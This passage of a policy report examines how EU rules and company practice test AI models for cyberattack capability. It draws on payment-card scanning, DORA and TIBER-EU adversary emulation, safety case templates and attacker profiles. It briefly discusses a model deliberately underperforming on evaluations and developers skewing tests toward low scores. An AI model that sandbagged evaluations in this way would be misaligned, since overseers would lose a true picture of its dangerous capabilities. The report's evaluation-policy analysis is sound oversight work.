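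Some of the failures were technical. The shop's logs show tens of thousands of requests from each scanner, so the scanners did test the shop's code for flaws but missed most of them. None of the six detected that the shop sent customers' login details without encryption.

Other failures are harder to excuse. Every scanner found that the shop's database was open to the internet, but only two failed the shop for it, even though this should mean automatic failure under the industry's guidelines. Rahaman and colleagues report in the body of the study that five of the six scanners broke the guidelines, but write in the abstract that none fully complied.

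The researchers then ran gentler checks, covering 17 of the flaws, on 1,203 real websites that take card payments. They found that 1,031 of them, or 86 per cent, had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. They assumed that the sites were certified, because banks require it, but did not confirm this for each one. Much of the total comes from one flaw, a missing integrity check on scripts loaded from other sites, which they found on 760 sites, so the figure doesn't measure how many sites a thief could easily rob.

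The study supports the claim that weak and strong tests can earn the same certificate. It doesn't show that vague wording is the cause, because the card standard is detailed. The standard has 12 requirements divided into 79 items, and the scanning guidelines list flaws that cause automatic failure. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that a lenient scanner might earn more because strict ones frustrate their customers, but they did not measure this. They also did not track whether cheap scanners were taking business from better ones, so the study can't confirm that the cheap test becomes the norm.

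The self-assessment questionnaire is even more like an ordinary checklist. The fullest version has 340 multiple-choice questions. A scanner can verify the answers to only 31 of them, and the bank has to trust the shop's answers to most of the rest.

### What AI companies' reports show

The best evidence about AI concerns how hard it is for the official to judge a test from its report. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 review on the blog AI Lab Watch, examines how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their models were not too dangerous to release. Its main criticism is that the companies published scores without explaining why those scores meant that a model was safe.

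OpenAI argued that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking exercises. One of its products, Deep Research, solved 70 per cent of them without internet access, and OpenAI did not say what score would be too high. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than an earlier model on three simulated networks. The earlier model had passed two of the three, so the new one must have done well, but Anthropic still concluded it had ruled out dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's scores were low enough to make its conclusion plausible, although it gave no threshold either.

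A score of 70 per cent is hard to interpret because it doesn't show what an attacker could do with the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a dangerous-capability evaluation should answer what a particular actor could accomplish with the model, or what the model could accomplish on its own. A company could answer this in a paragraph, so cost was not the main reason explanations were missing in 2025.

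The AI Lab Watch review also argues that companies tested their models too weakly. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Meta's conclusion that the model wasn't dangerous was still correct, but its tests couldn't have established that. In a test of AI research skills, DeepMind raised a score from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to give the model several attempts. The review describes its elicitation examples as cherry-picked, because the companies publish too little for a systematic comparison, so they show how large the effect can be without establishing how common it is.

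The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, later compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation with the Code's requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave details, but the comparison lists "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. These five companies may have done the work without publishing it. The missing details also don't prove a breach of the Code, because signatories must give this information to the AI Office and Meta never signed.

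Results are hard to compare even among the three companies that gave details. OpenAI reported results for its hacking exercises and simulated networks with 12 attempts per task, while DeepMind used between 10 and 50 in its cyber evaluations. A model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has about a 72 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts, and over 99 per cent in 50. Two companies could therefore accurately report very different scores for equally capable models. OpenAI also said that it applied techniques such as removing refusals "where relevant", but did not specify in which evaluations.

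The compute budget has a similar effect. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the cap on an agent's compute changes its measured capability and how fast the best models seem to be improving. A company that wants a low score can give the agent less compute, and a reader who doesn't know the budget may mistake the result for evidence of safety.

Reports on chemical and biological tests show similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares such reports with a list of 23 reporting criteria. At least one company had at least partly met 16 of them, so most of the list is achievable. But no single report came close to meeting that many for any one test. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro never met more than 5 of 19.

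*Audit Cards* (2025), a study of evaluation reports more generally, found that most omit important context such as the evaluators' background, conflicts of interest and access to the model. It also found that most regulations and frameworks give little guidance on rigorous reporting.

These reviews show that readers often can't judge an AI evaluation from the published report. They don't show that vague law caused the problem, and the reports in the AI Lab Watch review date from before Article 55 applied. The reviews also don't show a company replacing an expensive test with a cheap one because a regulator would accept either. The prediction that companies will do this is based on incentives and on experience in other industries, and OpenAI's handling of Astra is some evidence against it. But OpenAI was announcing a danger in that case. Claims of safety are harder to support, because failed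 attacks prove less than successful ones, and the 2025 reports were weakest on these claims.

### The Code's route for "similarly safe" models

One provision of the Code lets companies replace some of the more expensive scrutiny with cheap tests. If a company shows that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, it doesn't have to bring in independent external evaluators before release, give outside researchers free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the new model is similarly safe for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to that report.

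The company must still do its own evaluation of the model, though it can reuse parts of earlier assessments that remain appropriate. The exemptions therefore mostly remove outside scrutiny, which is the most likely way to discover that the company's own tests were too weak.

The older model, which the Code calls a safe reference model, must have completed the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The company must know the older model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. It then has to establish three things about the new model under Appendix 2.2:

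- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has grown.

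The benchmarks must be at least state of the art, and the company must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information. It must also give the AI Office a justification for using this route. If the old model loses its status as a reference, the company has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped.

Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier, has a successor. Heron 2 also scores 55 per cent on the question set, but it can work for longer without losing track of its plan, and it takes over the simulated network in six of ten runs instead of two. On the question set alone, it would qualify as similarly safe. The network result would disqualify it, but only if the developer ran that test again. A developer that reused Heron's old network result could truthfully say that it knew of no difference. The AI Office could object that the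 old result was no longer appropriate for a model with better planning, but it would have to know that the planning had improved.

A benchmark can also quickly become too easy to distinguish between two models. If Heron had scored 98 per cent, a far more dangerous successor could score at most two points higher. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, models now come close to full marks on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk, though they mostly scored below human experts in early 2023. The requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should exclude such tests, provided that someone checks compliance.

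Small increases might also add up over several generations. If five successive models each score two points more than the one before, the fifth would score ten points more than the original. The Code is unclear on whether a model that used this route can serve as the reference for the next one. The AI Office could refuse to accept it on the grounds that it skipped the external evaluation and so never completed the full assessment.

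There is still a good case for the provision, because companies release many minor versions, and a full external evaluation of a slightly smaller or cheaper model would occupy testers who are needed elsewhere. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends a similar way to save resources when deciding which models count as a systemic risk. Every model would first take a fairly cheap test, and the expensive tests would be mainly for the capable ones.

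A first test of this kind must rarely miss a dangerous model. In the invented example above, the cheap test catches 30 per cent of dangerous models and the costly test catches 90 per cent. If only models flagged by the cheap test go on to the costly one, the two together catch 27 per cent (0.3 × 0.9, assuming independent errors), which is fewer than the cheap test catches alone. A first test that caught 95 per cent would raise the combined figure to about 86 per cent. Even if it also flagged many harmless models, the costly test would clear them.

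### Whether detailed rules would work better

Companies can also game rules that specify the test in detail. Suppose a law required ten attempts on a simulated network of at least eight machines. A developer that wanted a low score could give the model a tiny compute budget or choose eight unusually well-protected machines. If the law also fixed the budget and the machines, the developer could train its model to fail on that particular network. Rahaman and colleagues warn of the same problem with the test shops that the payment card industry uses to approve scanners. If the flaws in these shops never change, a scanner can be tuned to those flaws and pass without inspecting thoroughly. The industry's council told them that it keeps changing its tests for this reason.

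Detailed rules also go out of date. One proposal would have the authorities update capability benchmarks and thresholds every six months, and Vanschoren suggests extending it to safety benchmarks and letting better methods replace old ones. Few legislatures could update rules that often, although an agency might. But his study also supports the case for detailed rules, because it calls for standardised procedures and protection against gaming. Without them, companies can manipulate the results and nobody can compare one model with another.

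The Code's drafters deliberately left its requirements open-ended. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, which are fixed measures of whether a company has done enough, and said not to expect any in the final version. The drafters strengthened the reporting duties instead. This is a reasonable exchange only if the AI Office can recognise a weak test from a report.

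Legal scholars have debated this choice for decades under the name "rules versus standards". A rule, such as a speed limit, sets out in advance what is required, while a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully, leaves that to whoever applies it later. A standard in this sense is almost the opposite of a technical standard. In an influential 1992 economic analysis, the American law professor Louis Kaplow argued that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, because companies have to guess what a standard demands and officials have to work it out case by case. Rules are therefore worth the extra cost of writing them when similar cases come up often.

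By that argument, an open duty suits AI fairly well. Perhaps 5 to 15 companies build models in the EU's systemic-risk class, and each new model may need different tests from the last, so a detailed rule would apply to few cases before it needed rewriting. Detailed rules make more sense in the payment-card industry, where millions of shops have similar problems, though even there the scanners ignored some of the rules.

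But the argument assumes that an official or a court will eventually decide what the open-ended duty means. By early November 2026, neither had done so for cyber-capability evaluations in the EU. Until the Commission rejects an evaluation and explains why, "appropriate" will mean roughly what the companies take it to mean.

A detailed rule would give an official firmer grounds for rejecting a weak test, but the official would still have to act on them. Two scanners failed the shop for its open database, while four others using the same guidelines passed it. A drafter can also combine the two approaches by specifying the attacker and the test conditions in the rule and allowing the exercises to change.

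## Stating which attacker and which harm the test must cover

"Disrupting a hospital" is too vague to test. One tester may picture an encrypted server in a single clinic, and another the loss of patient records across a whole region. A scope requirement should therefore start with a harm that two testers would understand the same way, such as "loss of access to patient records in a group of ten hospitals for at least three days".

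The harm determines where the attack ends. The drafter then needs an attacker profile, a written description of how many attackers are assumed and their skill, time, money and prior access. Given both, a tester can list the stages between the attacker and the harm, work out which ones hold the attacker back today, and choose tests that show whether the model makes those stages easier.

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own trade body, similarly advises companies in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) to start with the most severe outcomes and write scenarios that name the attacker, the flaws exploited, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely impact. It also advises them to state their assumptions, including the tools and skills an attack needs and which flaws and intentions are in scope.

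Starting from the worst outcome can leave out damage that builds up across many small attacks. The Forum leaves open how to define help that accumulates across many novices. A drafter can partly account for such damage by stating the harm per year as well as per attack.

### Finding the stages that hold attackers back

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Google DeepMind researchers tried to identify which stages of an attack AI could make cheaper. They analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of past incidents, and chose seven typical attack chains based on how common and damaging each was and how much AI might help. The seven are phishing (tricking people with fake messages), malware, denial of service (flooding a system with traffic), interception of other people's traffic, zero-day attacks (which use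 flaws unknown to the software's maker) and two common attacks on websites, SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

The recorded attempts show what attackers wanted from AI, such as help with a script, but not whether an attack succeeded because of it. Part of the evidence comes from Google's analysis of how known hacking groups used its Gemini model, so it may miss groups that prefer other models. The seven chains are also closer to techniques than to harms. A gang attacking a hospital might use three of them in one operation, so a drafter can't name a chain in place of a harm.

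To find the expensive stages, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of thirteen major attacks since 2010, including the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. The experts estimated how many days a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each stage without AI, and any other costs. The researchers priced a year of that expert's work at $500,000 and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of the attack's total cost.

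| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Preparing malware and other tools | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivering them to the target | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploiting a flaw | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installing lasting access | 2 | 3.2% |
| Controlling the captured machines | 3 | 6.4% |
| Pursuing the final goal | 5 | 17.6% |

Preparation accounted for over a third of the cost, while exploitation, which gets much of the attention in AI evaluations, accounted for about a tenth. This partly depends on how the work is classified, because writing exploit code can count as preparation. The numbers are also rough. No attack had more than two separate estimates, and one espionage campaign, SolarWinds, raised the last stage's average share from 11 to 17.6 per cent.

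More importantly, these estimates reflect the effort required of only one kind of attacker. A Google expert might take an hour to write a script that would take an amateur weeks, so a survey of amateurs would probably find different bottlenecks. The drafter has to choose an attacker profile before anyone can say which stages matter.

DeepMind's researchers then propose testing the model on the bottleneck stages of an attack and measuring how much it reduces the time, skill or money they require. They compare using a representative set of attacks to measuring inflation with a basket of goods. In their trial, they inferred potential savings from the share of exercises the model solved, which is weaker evidence than timing people who work with and without the model.

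The Frontier Model Forum recommends a simpler version called a bottleneck assessment. The tester checks whether the model is significantly better than other available resources at planning an attack, finding an unknown flaw, writing complex malware, gaining privileges inside a network, or autonomously attacking a well-protected target. The comparison matters because a model that only matches a free hacking tool adds little for an attacker who already has that tool.

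### What capability scores leave out

A model can get better at cyberattacks without helping attackers much. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a full risk assessment identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A capability test covers the hazard but only part of the frequency, which also depends on whether attackers adopt the model. Adoption depends on whether the model saves them money, lets them reach more victims, needs little expertise and helps them evade defences.

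Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and could write fluent emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023. An industry monitoring group saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. They infer that writing emails had probably not been limiting scammers, though they accept that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

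They also wrote 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask an AI assistant, and asked them of three leading models of the time. The models answered at least 90 per cent of the questions and got between 33 and 55 per cent right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still judged the risk moderate, because the answers sped up known techniques but did not enable a complete novice to carry out an attack. That judgment is out of date, since the models tested included GPT-4 and today's are far stronger. But it shows that two people can interpret the same score very differently.

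A low score can also be more worrying once costs are considered. Suppose a model completes a task in one attempt out of ten, and each attempt costs $50, so a success costs $500 on average. A human expert who needs five days for the same task costs $10,000, at the $500,000 salary above and 250 working days a year. An attacker who can tolerate nine failures would choose the model, provided that the failures don't alert the victim. A report that gave only the 10 per cent success rate would leave out this cost difference.

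Developers may use the argument as an excuse not to test. They can easily claim that attackers have no reason to adopt a capability, but the claim is hard to check and can stop being true when prices fall. Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so broad testing serves as an early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. A regulator can accept both points by using economics to decide which tests come first and how to read the results, while not letting a forecast of attackers' behaviour replace a test.

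### The chain of claims behind a finding of safety

A developer that concludes from a few exercises that its model is safe relies on several claims it may never have written down. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out these claims. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Regulators and companies already use safety cases in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. This template covers an argument from inability, which is an argument that the model could not do serious harm even without safeguards.

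Slightly simplified, the argument runs as follows:

1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This follows if it adds no unacceptable risk through known kinds of attack, and if the developer would notice and stop any new kind in time.
2. For known kinds of attack, the developer has listed the relevant combinations of attacker, method and target. One combination is a data analyst with no security training who looks for flaws in critical infrastructure and exploits them.
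3. In each combination, the model can't raise the attacker to the level of a more capable one. The data analyst, for instance, does not become as effective as a junior security professional.
4. The developer has chosen exercises that stand in for the real attack, and a score that separates the two levels of attacker.
5. The model scored below that line in every relevant set-up, such as working alone or helping a person.
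6. The testers tried hard enough, and the model did not deliberately underperform.

At most steps, the developer must also defend a supporting claim, such as that the list of attackers is complete or that the exercises are representative. Goemans and colleagues attach "defeaters" to these claims, which are known ways for them to fail. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the developer's list could have gaps. Developers also have a commercial reason to choose exercises that their model does badly on.

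The template treats each claim as either true or false, but suggests using probabilities in later versions. If a finding of safety depends on five independent claims that are each 90 per cent likely to be true, the probability that all five are true is only about 59 per cent (0.9^5). The model might still be safe if one claim is false, but the developer would no longer have shown that it is.

The template requires developers to test at least the "easiest" combinations, on the reasoning that a model that can't enable a simple attack is unlikely to enable a harder one. This requirement would cause trouble in a regulation. The reasoning seems sensible for a weak model, but a model could be poor at guiding a beginner through an attack and still be excellent at finding flaws for an expert who knows how to exploit them. Testing only the easy cases would not rule that out.

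The template also counts help as uplift only when it moves an attacker to a higher level. A professional gang that becomes twice as fast is still a professional gang, so step 3 would record no uplift. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their approach also needs to cover larger and more frequent attacks.

### When failing a substitute task proves little

Much depends on step 4. A developer is not allowed to attack a working hospital to test whether its model can do it, so testers use a substitute, which researchers call a proxy task. If the model fails the substitute, the developer concludes that it would fail the real attack.

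Barnett and Thiergart (2024) state in *Declare and Justify* that this inference holds only if success at the substitute is necessary for success at the real task, not merely similar to it. For example, a burglar who can't pick a lock will fail a lock-picking test but may still get into the house through an open window.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, gives it forty exercises that each require exploiting a software flaw, and this time Heron fails them all. The developer reports that Heron can't help anyone break into a hospital. A gang then has Heron write a persuasive message to a hospital employee, who replies with a password, and the gang gets in without exploiting a software flaw. The exercises may have been excellent tests of exploitation, but they were a poor substitute for testing whether Heron could help someone break in, because there was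 another way to do it. The developer could add an exercise on deceiving staff, but that would not cover a route that nobody had thought of.

The inference can also fail because the exercise is harder than reality. A tester might use fully updated software, while the hospital has an old scanner that its manufacturer no longer supports. Or the model might complete nine steps out of ten and score zero, even though a human partner could easily do the tenth.

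Sometimes the substitute measures the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an argument by Cormac Herley, a security researcher, that some scammers make their emails obviously suspicious so that only the most gullible people reply and they waste no time on anyone else. If Herley is right, a test of how convincingly a model writes would not measure the skill these scammers need. The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching each threat to a test, but its example of a cyber benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which consists of ordinary software repairs. A model could fail at those repairs and still be useful to someone attacking a hospital.

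The same problem arises statistically when successes are rare. A model with a 5 per cent chance of taking over a network will fail ten independent attempts in a row about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10), yet a gang that used it on 100 similar hospitals could expect about five successes. After ten failures in ten attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 31 per cent (the upper end of the exact 95 per cent confidence interval).

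A model's failure on a substitute exercise is still some evidence that it cannot complete the real stage. A developer can strengthen that evidence by making the substitute easier than the real stage, for instance by giving the model a working password and switching off the defences. If the model still fails many times, even with an expert helping, the claim of inability is much stronger. A claim that the model is dangerous needs an exercise at least as hard as the real stage. One exercise will rarely support both claims well, so the developer should state in its submission which claim each exercise supports.

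### Making developers declare their assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, would put these assumptions into regulation. Developers would have to publish a list of what their evaluations take for granted and justify each item, and outside experts would review the justifications. For an existing model they identify three main assumptions:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
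- The substitute tasks are valid in the sense just described.
- The evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities.

Predictions about future models need seven more, such as that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to act on them.

They think developers may be able to justify the first three for misuse by people, because evaluators can study what attackers know and give themselves better access to the model than attackers would have. They see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, since it might find routes that no human would consider.

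Under the proposal, development should stop if a developer's justifications are inadequate, just as it should if the tests reveal a danger. On the proposal's own view, many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well, so the rule could halt a good deal of work on models that are in fact harmless. The proposal's defence would be that nobody can know which models those are. A drafter who finds this too strong can still require the declaration but attach a milder consequence. If an assumption is badly supported, the developer would have to treat the model as having the capability and protect it accordingly.

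Declarations could also become another checklist. "We assume that our exercises are representative" would satisfy the wording but give an official no useful information. It would help to require developers to name an observation that would disprove each assumption. Heron's developer might write, "We assume that an attacker must exploit a software flaw to enter the network. This is false if staff can be persuaded to give up passwords." An official with no technical training could then see why the assumption might fail.

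Some assumptions would have to stay confidential, and Barnett and Thiergart accept this where publishing them would alert attackers to new methods. The regulator and the outside reviewers would still need to see these assumptions.

### The Code's attacker applied to a hospital group

A drafter in the EU can start from the attacker profile in the Code of Practice's rules on protecting models from theft. It describes a group of ten professionals with several months and up to EUR 1 million, which Samwald and colleagues call "non-state external threats". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that each company must set a "Security Goal" specifying which attackers its defences are meant to withstand.

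Suppose the group's ten people each work 20 days a month for four months, a total of 800 person-days. The table shows how they divide this time among the stages of an attack on the ten hospitals, before and after the group gets a new model. All the figures are invented.

| Stage | Days without the model | Days with the model | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about staff, suppliers and exposed machines | 120 | 120 | Research exercise on a fictional hospital group |
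| Preparing malware and other tools | 280 | 140 | Timed work by professionals, with and without the model |
| Getting into the first machine | 160 | 160 | Exploitation exercises and simulated deception of staff |
| Reaching the records undetected | 200 | 100 | Simulated network with active defenders |
| Encrypting the records and backups | 40 | 40 | None at first, because it takes only 5% of the effort |
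| Total | 800 | 560 | |

The model cuts the work by 30 per cent, so the group can carry out ten attacks in the time it used to need for seven. The attacks are no more sophisticated than before. A developer would find no change if it tested only the first break-in, or only whether attackers had risen to a higher level.

A drafter who uses the profile this way should first state whether its budget includes wages. At the salary in DeepMind's survey, ten experts would cost about $1.7 million for four months, well over the group's budget, so either the group's members are paid less or the budget excludes their wages. Later topics in this report, such as how to turn the profile into tools and computing power for the test, also depend on the answer.

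Borrowing an attacker profile from model security has some precedent, since Goemans and colleagues matched several of their attacker levels to categories from a RAND study on preventing model theft. But the Code's group would fall between two of the levels they define, the "practitioner", with a budget of up to $1,000, and the moderately resourced state, which spends up to $1–10 million. They list an "expert" between these two levels but don't define it.

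The profile only partly carries over from judging a company's defences to testing how much a model helps attackers. Defences that can stop ten professionals can probably stop an amateur too. But advice from a model may help professionals little and still greatly increase what an amateur can do. A test based only on the ten professionals would therefore miss amateurs, whom the Code's definition of cyber offence also covers.

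The Code also states no goal for the group, though the group's place in the Code implies that it wants to steal a model from an AI company. A thief may reasonably spend the whole budget on that one company, while a ransomware gang can divide its effort among many hospitals and give up on the difficult ones. The drafter therefore has to specify the harm and whether the budget applies to each victim or to the whole campaign.

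A reasonable requirement would use the Code's group for one scenario, an amateur for another, and the model acting without human direction for a third. It could leave out well-funded states, because testers can't easily match those states' private data and specialised tools. It should then state the exclusion, so that nobody reads a good result as reassurance about them.

### Comparison with OpenAI's Critical level

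OpenAI defines danger in a quite different way. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems "without human intervention".
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

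Neither condition refers to a human attacker's skill, time or budget. This makes the definition easier to test, because an evaluator can examine the model without guessing who will use it. The definition also covers every kind of attacker, since both amateurs and professionals could use a model that needs no guidance.

When OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at this level, it cited the expert test on a hardened browser and operating system, in an explanation that closely followed the first condition. Whether those two count as "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation.

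The invented model in the hospital table would probably meet neither condition. It saves ten professionals 240 days of work, but they still direct every step, and the hospitals may not be hardened. OpenAI's lower "High" level fits this case better because it covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations.

Other companies' thresholds have a similar gap. The Frontier Model Forum finds that they mostly concern help for people with little expertise and attacks that run without people, and that they generally don't address highly skilled, well-resourced groups. One exception in its table is Microsoft's highest level, which includes enabling an expert, well-resourced attacker to use new strategies against hardened targets. So when a developer says its model is below its top threshold, an official usually can't tell from that how much the model would help the gang.

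## Requiring adversary emulation

An attacker profile improves a test only if the tester follows it. A developer could describe a ransomware gang in detail and then give the model unrelated hacking exercises. A rule can prevent this by requiring adversary emulation, a test that reproduces an attack from start to finish, following the goals and methods of a particular kind of real attacker.

Suppose the hospital group from the previous section wants to know whether the gang could reach its patient records. The table compares adversary emulation with three cheaper tests.

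| Test | What the tester does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Runs a program that checks the hospitals' machines for known flaws | Whether anyone could use the flaws to reach the records |
| Ordinary penetration test | Tries to break into one system, such as the appointments website | Most staff, most other systems and the response to an attack |
| Isolated exercise | Solves a puzzle built around one flaw, away from the hospitals | The hospitals themselves |
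| Adversary emulation | Plays the gang, from first research to reaching the records, while security staff work as usual | Attackers with other goals or methods |

Attackers often combine weaknesses that look minor separately. A penetration test of the appointments website might find that it reveals employees' names, which few people would call urgent. But the gang could phone the helpdesk posing as one of those employees, get the password reset and log in.

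*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the rules for adversary emulation at banks and other financial companies. In its preamble, the European Commission describes ordinary penetration tests as useful but often limited to "a single system or environment in isolation". They don't cover a targeted attack on a whole organisation, including its people and procedures.

### A shared catalogue of attacker behaviour

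Testers need a common vocabulary to show which of an attacker's methods they reproduced. Many use MITRE ATT&CK, a free public catalogue from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It lists tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage of an attack, such as obtaining administrator privileges. Under each tactic, it lists the techniques real attackers have used to achieve that aim. It also links techniques to known hacking groups, so a tester can look up groups that resemble the gang and build a scenario from the techniques they use.

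The catalogue also makes reports easier to compare. "The model moved through the network" could mean that it reused a stolen password or that it exploited a software flaw, and a hospital would defend against these differently. If two developers label their results with catalogue entries, an official can see which method each model used and whether either developer did not test evasion.

British financial regulators published results in this form for the first time in the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, a summary of that year's tests on financial firms. It reports 469 successful tactics in 13 tests, or about 36 per test. The total presumably includes repeated uses of the same tactic, since ATT&CK's main list has fewer than twenty.

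A rule that relies too heavily on the catalogue could create another form of checklist testing. A developer could test forty techniques one at a time and never find out whether the model can combine them. The Bank of England points out that real attackers may skip stages, repeat them or change their plans. A rule should therefore require testers to use the catalogue to label what happened during a complete attack, rather than as a list of things to test.

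### The rules for banks

Financial regulators already require some companies to undergo a form of adversary emulation called threat-led penetration testing. This is an authorised attack on a company's live systems, based on intelligence about its likely attackers.

In the EU, the duty comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Article 26, reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, requires selected financial companies to carry out such a test at least every three years, although their supervisor can change the frequency. Each test must cover several or all of a company's critical or important functions and be performed on the live systems that support them. Article 27 sets requirements for the testers and lets a company use its own staff only if the authority approves.

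The Commission's 2025 regulation contains the detailed technical standards. The companies it covers include banks that regulators class as systemically important and payment companies that handled more than EUR 150 billion in each of the previous two years. The authority can exempt a company whose size and risks don't justify a test.

The Commission based the standards on TIBER-EU, a testing framework that the European Central Bank (ECB) maintains with national central banks. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is a practical handbook for these tests. A company that completes a TIBER-EU test also satisfies DORA if it meets the authority's formal requirements. The UK has run its own scheme, CBEST, since 2014. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a firm takes part when a regulator requests it, when the firm proposes it in consultation with the regulator,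 or after an incident.

#### Who takes part

An EU test involves five groups:

- The control team consists of a few company employees who manage the test.
- The blue team consists of the staff who defend the company and don't know about the test.
- The threat intelligence provider is an outside firm that researches likely attackers and proposes scenarios.
- The testers, or red team, carry out the attack.
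- The test managers are officials who supervise the test for the authority.

The blue team is not told about the test because security staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual. Only the control team, the company's board, the testers, the intelligence provider and the authority may know about it, and they use a code name for it where possible. If an employee detects the attack, the control team has to keep the alarm from escalating and propose a way to continue the test in secret.

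The standards require an external red team to have a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration and red team testing, and at least two more testers with two years each. The team's members must have at least five earlier assignments between them. The intelligence provider must assign a manager with five years' experience in threat intelligence and at least one colleague with two. A company may hire people who don't meet these requirements only in exceptional circumstances, and it must record how it reduces the extra risk.

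A company that tests with its own staff must still hire external testers for every third test. The ECB notes that banks classed as significant under DORA can't use their own staff for any test.

#### From notification to attestation

Preparation starts when the authority notifies the company. Within six months, the company must write a document that lists its critical or important functions, explains which ones the test will include, and names the systems that support those. The document must also describe the "flags", the objectives the testers will try to reach. The company's board and the authority must both approve it.

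The intelligence provider then studies the company as an attacker would. It looks for leaked passwords, vulnerable software and revealing posts by employees, and identifies who might want to attack. The Commission says this typically takes about four weeks, but sets no minimum. The head of the control team selects at least three scenarios from the provider's proposals. The selection must include one that disrupts a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes confidential information.

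Before attacking, the testers write a plan, which the control team and the authority must approve. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, with progress reports at least weekly. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, so that they can test the later stages. The testers must list every leg-up in their report. Under TIBER-EU, the control team should not hand over the flags or switch off security controls as a leg-up.

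After the attack, the control team tells the defenders that it was a test. The testers have four weeks to submit their report, and the defenders have ten weeks to submit theirs. Within those ten weeks, the two sides also replay the attack together. Once the authority confirms that both reports are complete, the company has eight weeks to submit a summary and a plan for fixing each weakness.

A company that took the full six months to prepare and faced attacks for only the minimum 12 weeks could need about 14 months in total, not counting the time for the authority's approvals. CBEST tests take 9 to 12 months on average. The Bank of England suggests about 14 weeks for the penetration testing, but warns firms not to treat its timetable as fixed.

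#### What the authority does

The authority approves the scope, the intelligence report and the test plan, and can stop a company from hiring unsuitable testers, but it doesn't carry out the attack. At the end it issues an attestation that gives the dates, the functions covered, the length of the attack and whether the company used its own staff.

The attestation contains no grade, and the ECB says that a TIBER-EU test does not end in a pass or a fail. However, the test manager can refuse to recognise a test if, for example, someone compromises its secrecy. This partly avoids the problem with payment-card certificates, because a bank gains less from a lenient tester when the test cannot earn it a security certificate.

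Firms still have some incentive to skew the test in their favour, because every finding means repair work and an awkward conversation with the supervisor. CBEST therefore requires testers to tell the regulator if they suspect a firm of trying to do so. The Bank of England's examples are leaving vulnerable systems out of scope, warning security staff and pressuring testers.

### Results and cost

In the 13 CBEST tests of 2025, testers got in or moved further by exploiting basic weaknesses, including unpatched systems, weak passwords, and passwords that staff kept in spreadsheets or open shared folders. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. The scenarios most often imitated capable state hackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders, so even a test based on sophisticated attackers can reveal simple flaws.

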